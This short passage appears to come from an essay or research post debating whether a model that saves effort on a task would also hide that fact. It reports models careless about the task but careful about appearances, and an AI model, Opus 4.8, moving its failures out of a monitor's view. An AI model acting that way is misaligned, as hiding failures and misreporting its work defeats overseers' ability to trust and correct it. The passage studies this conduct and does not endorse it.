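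The disagreement depends largely on where the model saves effort. A truly indifferent model would have no reason to protect its score, so the comforting argument applies well to it. Greenblatt's models were careless about the task but careful about appearances, and Opus 4.8 once put considerable effort into moving its failures out of a monitor's view. A model like that could work hard to hide how little of the task it had done.
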